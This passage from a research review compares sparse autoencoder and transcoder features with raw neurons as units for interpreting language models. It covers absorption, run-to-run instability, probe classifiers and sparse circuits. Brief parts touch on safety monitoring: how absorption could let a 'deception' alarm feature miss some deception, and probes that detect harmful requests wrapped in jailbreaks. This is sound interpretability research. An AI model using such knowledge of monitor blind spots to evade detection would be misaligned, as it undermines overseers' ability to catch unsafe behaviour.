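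In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1, the network in which researchers had first studied polysemantic neurons closely. The known curve detectors in its early layers left gaps between the orientations they covered. SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and they also split some polysemantic neurons into more coherent parts. Since even this well-studied family was incomplete, a catalogue of neurons probably misses features elsewhere too. The original curve neurons were still real and important, so the SAEs added to what researchers had learned from neurons rather than overturning it.

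In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Mateusz Pach and colleagues compared SAE features with CLIP's original neurons. They scored each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a separate image model, and gave more weight to pairs of images that both activate the unit strongly. SAE features scored higher than the neurons, especially in wide and very sparse dictionaries. LLaVA receives its images through CLIP, and changing a feature's activation in CLIP also changed what LLaVA wrote about a picture.

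This kind of score measures visual coherence, which is not quite the same as having one meaning. If pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and pictures of different kinds have a similarity of 0.2, a unit that responds equally to many pictures of cats and of cars scores about 0.5, because half the pairs are mixed. But a unit that responds equally to photographs of Spider-Man and to his printed name would also score about 0.5 if the image model compares pictures by their appearance. The score can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a multimodal one, so part of the SAE features' advantage could come from splitting a single concept into different visual forms.

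## Whether dictionary features are better units than neurons

The case for replacing neurons with dictionary features depends on three claims: each feature has one meaning, the features are part of the model and not just products of the method that found them, and they explain or detect things that neurons and simpler tools miss. The blinded ratings from 2023 supported the first claim for a one-layer model. Researchers have since tested all three claims on larger models, with results much less favourable to dictionary features. Neurons have also done better than the 2023 ratings suggested.

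### Splitting and absorption

A large dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This split does little harm because both features have a clear meaning and are easy to find.

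Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which they named absorption. One dictionary feature was active on most tokens that begin with "s" and detected them with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe could recover the first letter from the same activations. A feature specific to "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's direction for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the feature's overlap with the probe's direction.

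The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions $s$ and $t$, which have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activation vector for the word "short" is $s + t$. Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary | Coefficients on "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature along $s$, one along $t$ | 1 and 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| One feature along $s$, one along $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ | 0 and 1.41 | $1.41\lambda$ |

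The second dictionary has the lower loss. Its encoder can turn off the general feature for "short" by taking the dot product of its input with $s - t$, which gives 0 for "short" and 1 for other words that begin with "s". Training a TopK SAE also favors the second dictionary, because it uses one of the $k$ active features instead of two.

Absorption can occur without superposition. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption therefore results from training for sparsity when some features imply others, and adding dimensions to the layer wouldn't prevent it.

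They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, since it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature has replaced it. But spelling is an extreme case, because every word implies its first letter, and nobody has measured how often absorption affects more abstract features. If it affected a "deception" feature used as an alarm, the alarm could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features, and the "deception" feature's top examples would not reveal the problem.

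### Are the most active features interpretable?

Researchers usually score an SAE by having a language model label each feature, testing the labels, and averaging the results. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that this gives a feature that is hardly ever active as much weight as one that is active all the time. They define a feature's dominance on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

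$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|c_i(x)|}{\sum_j |c_j(x)|}$$

The dictionaries had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, but in the median SAE examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on a typical input. In some SAEs, the top ten accounted for over 30%.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which ten have an interpretability score of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9. The plain average is 0.90, but if those ten carry 30% of the activation, the average weighted by activation is 0.78. Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the dominant features are systematically less interpretable than the others. They are also more redundant, meaning that several have nearly identical directions. An SAE can therefore look monosemantic by the usual average even though its most important features are polysemantic.

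Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raised the same concern in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They point out that a dictionary would get an excellent average score if nearly all its features each detected one specific pair of words, even if a few uninterpretable features did all the reconstruction. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

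Zhang and Wang found that sparser SAEs for GPT-2 Small had more dominant features rather than fewer in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. They suspect that the SAEs may become sparser by suppressing minor features and concentrating activity in a few major ones.

Labels from language models are imperfect evidence here too, because a feature active on many tokens may have a single meaning that is hard to put into words. But the result at least shows that the high average scores of SAEs are weak evidence about the features a researcher will encounter most often.

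### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary lists the features that a model really uses, training a second SAE on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

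By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for the same layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

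Many of the unshared features, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, had labels that predicted their activations well. So each run misses some interpretable features that another run would have found.

The amount of overlap between runs depends on the method. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries of the older type. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The effect of dictionary size is the biggest problem for the idea of a complete list of features, because larger dictionaries should come closer to completeness, yet they agree less from run to run.

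Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more favourable reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each dictionary feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them covered the same regions of activation space from run to run.

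For example, suppose some property of the text varies over a two-dimensional plane in activation space. One SAE covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the two SAEs share no features by Paulo and Belrose's standard. Yet both cover the same plane, which is part of the model, and differ only in their choice of directions within it, which depends on the training run.

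Stability doesn't prove that a feature is real, since two runs could make the same mistake, as with absorption. Artificial data avoids this uncertainty because the true features are known. Conjecture's interim report found that SAEs recover nearly all the features in such data. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

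### No dictionary size is the right one

Feature splitting raises the question of which dictionary size is correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features in large ones are often not atomic.

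One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from a larger SAE, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In a 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 Small, 657 features had no close counterpart in a 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

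A larger dictionary can also replace simple features with combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary therefore incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

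To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE), which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on the model.

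The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave out much of a direction such as "Einstein". A model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with that for scientists because the two have similar effects on the next word. Breaking down a direction doesn't show that the model assembles it from those parts. But anyone who wants a unique list of a model's features still has to justify preferring one dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues found no size that should be preferred. They recommend trying several and choosing one that suits the task.

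### Dictionary features against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be useful even if they don't find a model's true features, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on a practical task, training classifiers on a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on up to 128 dictionary features from Gemma 2 9B and compared it with standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

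A classifier trained on the raw activations can use any direction, but with little data it may fit chance patterns in the training set. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. So the researchers also tried very small training sets, uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

To make the comparison fair, they measured how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAEs to the available methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked the SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered average performance. Adding them gave no meaningful gain with scarce data or uneven classes either. Validation data would be misleading when labels were wrong or the test data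 had changed, so in those cases they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better.

A dictionary feature with an apparently clear meaning can detect something narrower than its label suggests. One feature labelled as mentions of living rooms mostly detected the English phrase. It identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was inactive on the French phrase.

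Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. They compared classifiers that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text with classifiers that used the highest value of each activation coordinate. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this baseline is weak, because the coordinates are unlikely to form a privileged basis and so their maxima mean little. In their own tests on 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that used the maxima beat standard single-token classifiers 19.6% of the time. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

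SAEs did help find errors in datasets. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often did not match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels and so had not learned the errors in them. But logistic regression could also have revealed the problem, since most of the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels were mislabelled too.

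### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task more relevant to safety. They trained classifiers to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model comply. The test set used different sources and jailbreaks from the training set. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

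A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single dictionary feature could fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAEs leaving out relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC on the new jailbreaks 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations. The first probe could use all the features at once, so the restriction to a few features can't explain this gap.

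The team considered several explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. They couldn't tell which was right, but thought either would count against SAEs as a practical tool.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that these experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a human label such as "harmful intent" need not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. He thought the results were evidence about classifying with a small set of interpretable concepts, whatever method supplies them. This is a good reason not to treat the failure as proof of bad features, but it doesn't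 explain why the reconstruction loses information. A co-author of the post replied that the change of view rested on several failed applications and on known defects such as absorption, and that convincing uses should have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

Marks prefers to use SAEs on problems where no available labels isolate the unwanted concept. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of biographies by finding the relevant dictionary features and ablating them. An ordinary probe would need labelled examples of gender to do this. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

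The interpretability company Goodfire argues, in an article on detecting personal information for Rakuten, that most evaluations may understate the practical value of SAEs because they use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism applies to many of the 113 datasets, but both studies also tested changed data, and the SAEs did no better there.

These experiments show that a linear probe trained on labelled data is hard to outperform when one already knows what to look for. It would be hard to outperform with neurons as well as with dictionary features, and none of the experiments compared the two.

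### Sparse circuits of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers had begun tracing circuits through dictionary features because they believed circuits of neurons would be far too large. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and found that this belief came partly from measuring the wrong numbers.

The model completes phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the researchers measure how strongly it prefers "have" to "has". Let $m$ be this preference. To test a circuit, they hold everything outside it at its average value and compute

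$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when all units are at their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also do the reverse, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the rest intact. The same ratio should then be 0, since otherwise something outside the circuit can also do the job.

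Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which comes after multiplication by the down-projection matrix $W_2$. This multiplication makes a sparse signal dense. Suppose only one neuron is active, with a value of 2, and its column of $W_2$ is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The output is (1, −1, 1, −1), so four numbers are now needed where one represented the neuron's activity before. In a real model it takes thousands, and each of them also contains contributions from all the other neurons. SAEs trained on the output can undo some of this mixing, so comparing them with the output's coordinates gave them an advantage that had nothing to do with neurons.

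Moving to the hidden layer closed most of the gap, and a better way of choosing the units closed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's importance by averaging the gradient over several steps between two inputs, here the singular and plural versions of a sentence. Arora and colleagues instead replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are exact for the sentence at hand. They did this by treating attention weights, normalization factors and part of each neuron's gate as constants. A unit's score is then

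$$\text{score} = \Delta h \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

where $\Delta h$ is the difference in the unit's activation between the two versions. They used the approximation only to choose the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so the neuron circuits were as sparse as those made of SAE features. (The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units.) Neurons also have the advantage of being parts of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include that error as an extra, unexplained unit. In a second experiment, the researchers traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

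However, a sparse circuit of neurons doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic, because the circuit only describes what they contribute on one kind of input, and monosemanticity is a claim about all inputs. For example, a neuron might be active on both plural subjects and Korean text. The test sentences are all in English and follow four patterns, so on them this neuron would behave exactly like one that only detects plurals. The scoring also leaves out anything the neuron does equally in the singular and plural versions, because $\Delta h$ is then zero.

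A circuit of 200 units also doesn't show that each unit is meaningful, even on these sentences. The units' other contributions may cancel out when the model adds them up, just as three mixed neurons together identify "social security". But the result does show that someone who wants to explain one behaviour may not need a dictionary.

### Neurons inside transcoders

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE, trained to imitate an MLP layer instead of rebuilding one set of activations. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP's output:

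$$\hat y = W_d\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e) + b_d, \qquad L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\|^2$$

Each transcoder feature has an input direction that determines when it is active and an output direction that determines what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron also has an input direction and an output direction, so researchers can compare features and neurons directly.

This is what Shabalin and Piotrowski did for 13 public transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, a distinct group of features matched a single neuron closely in both directions, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. (Neurons in these models are gated and can be positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign.)

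Such features were a minority of the dictionary but were active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, which has 1 billion parameters, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of all feature activations. In the late layers of the largest, which has 27 billion, they made up 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations. They were rare in early layers. A researcher who uses a transcoder to avoid studying neurons will therefore often still be studying them in late layers.

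Features that match a neuron are also much more likely to reappear in another training run, as a series of transcoders of increasing size shows:

| Features in the dictionary | Reappear in another run | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

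About nine in ten features that match a neuron reappear, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the features that match a neuron correspond reliably to something in the MLP. That seems too strong for the largest dictionary, where more than half of the features that reappear match no single neuron. These could be stable combinations of several neurons. In this series, features that match neurons accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations, so whether they account for over half depends on how the transcoder was trained.

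The transcoder copies many of the MLP layer's neurons, which suggests that they are good units for describing what the layer computes. Copying neurons is an easy way to imitate the layer because a transcoder has the same form, but the transcoder could in principle have learned an SAE-like dictionary of better directions instead.

The copies aren't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical feature was active only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. It behaved like the neuron with a higher threshold, keeping the strong activations but dropping many weaker ones.

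Neurons mix concepts mostly in their weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well one can distinguish the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. With only the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activation, neurons did noticeably worse, and the examples for a single neuron formed several coherent groups. So neurons remain polysemantic, as the history of misleading top examples suggests.

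The comparison on practical tasks was mixed. When the researchers repeated the 113 classification tasks using only each layer's strongest neuron activations, neurons matched or beat transcoder features on all eight models. The main exception was recognizing specific pairs of words, so the researchers tested 1,500 such pairs. For each pair, they selected the best neuron and the best transcoder feature and checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the pair. The text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and close to 0% for neurons.

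The neurons nevertheless had an average AUC of 0.988 on these pairs, which shows how misleading this measure can be for rare features. If a pair occurs once in 100,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.988 means that a typical occurrence ranks below about 1,200 other tokens, or 1.2% of them. Although the neuron responds to the pair, almost all the tokens that activate it as strongly are something else.

Neurons did better in a Gemma 4 model that splits its MLPs into many experts and so has far more neurons. In that model, the strongest text contained the right pair 20.1% of the time. This fits the idea that neurons are polysemantic partly because there are too few of them, but the models also differ in other ways.

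Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions were poor at first, but after the researchers trained a single linear map to correct the output, they were closer to the original model's predictions than when transcoders replaced the MLPs. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what they reconstruct seems irrelevant to the model's behaviour. But the comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions, while a transcoder normally learns only to match the MLP's output.

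### Models trained to have cleaner neurons

One can train a model whose neurons are easier to interpret from the start, instead of decomposing a finished model. In the SoLU models, mixed features could still pass through in weak activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, prevented this by setting all but the eight largest activations in each MLP layer to zero. To make up for the lost capacity, they gave each layer 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream. They trained this five-layer model on simple children's stories.

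A language model then labelled 100 random neurons and used each label to guess which of 20 new passages activate the neuron:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary, equally good at prediction | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| (Guessing) | | 50% |

Extra width alone therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The test samples strongly activating passages more often than weak ones, so it could miss some rare second meanings. But in this model, a weak signal can't be obscured by thousands of slightly active neurons.

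The circuits were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons together reproduced 95% of the probability the model assigned to "eat". Some responded to words such as "something", others to hunger, and later ones promoted verbs. Making a hunger neuron's activation strongly negative lowered the probability of "eat" and raised that of unrelated verbs. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

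Unlike ordinary language models, the model also has a known set of units against which to test dictionary learning. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of its layers, with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. This favours transcoders, but 0.71 is not very impressive, because the transcoder saw the layer's input and had almost the same form as the layer, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. The SAE's result is stronger evidence against dictionary learning, because its training data were sums of eight directions out of 8,192, as the method assumes.

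In another experiment, an ordinary dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one ended up with neurons that each mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This directly shows that compressing a layer of clean units into fewer neurons makes those neurons polysemantic.

It is uncertain how well the approach would scale. In these small models, a layer with 8 active neurons had to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to predict equally well. But children's stories contain far fewer concepts than the internet. On more varied text, Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons remained polysemantic even when activations were extremely sparse.

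In 2025, Gao and others made the weights sparse instead of the activations. When most weights are zero, each neuron has few connections for a researcher to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as compact and easy to inspect. Sparse weights address the problem of meanings multiplying across connections more directly than sparse activations do, but they don't by themselves give each neuron one meaning.

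### Changing priorities

The disappointing results led the Google DeepMind team to stop prioritising basic research on SAEs in 2025. They still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexpected behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. For example, they had used an SAE feature for question marks to discover that only the harmless examples in their training data contained questions. But they no longer expected SAEs to transform the field, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

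Researchers at Anthropic kept using learned features, but in 2025 they traced circuits with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. One of their case studies examined how a model names the capital of the state a city is in. Arora and colleagues later repeated this study with neurons and got similar results.

Barez and colleagues distinguish between ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, and pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their performance on practical tasks. The choice of unit matters much more for ambitious interpretability, because a complete explanation needs a full list of parts, and neither neurons nor current dictionaries provide one. A monitor for unsafe behaviour only has to give the right warning, and it can do so using a direction even if the direction is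 not a fundamental unit of the model.
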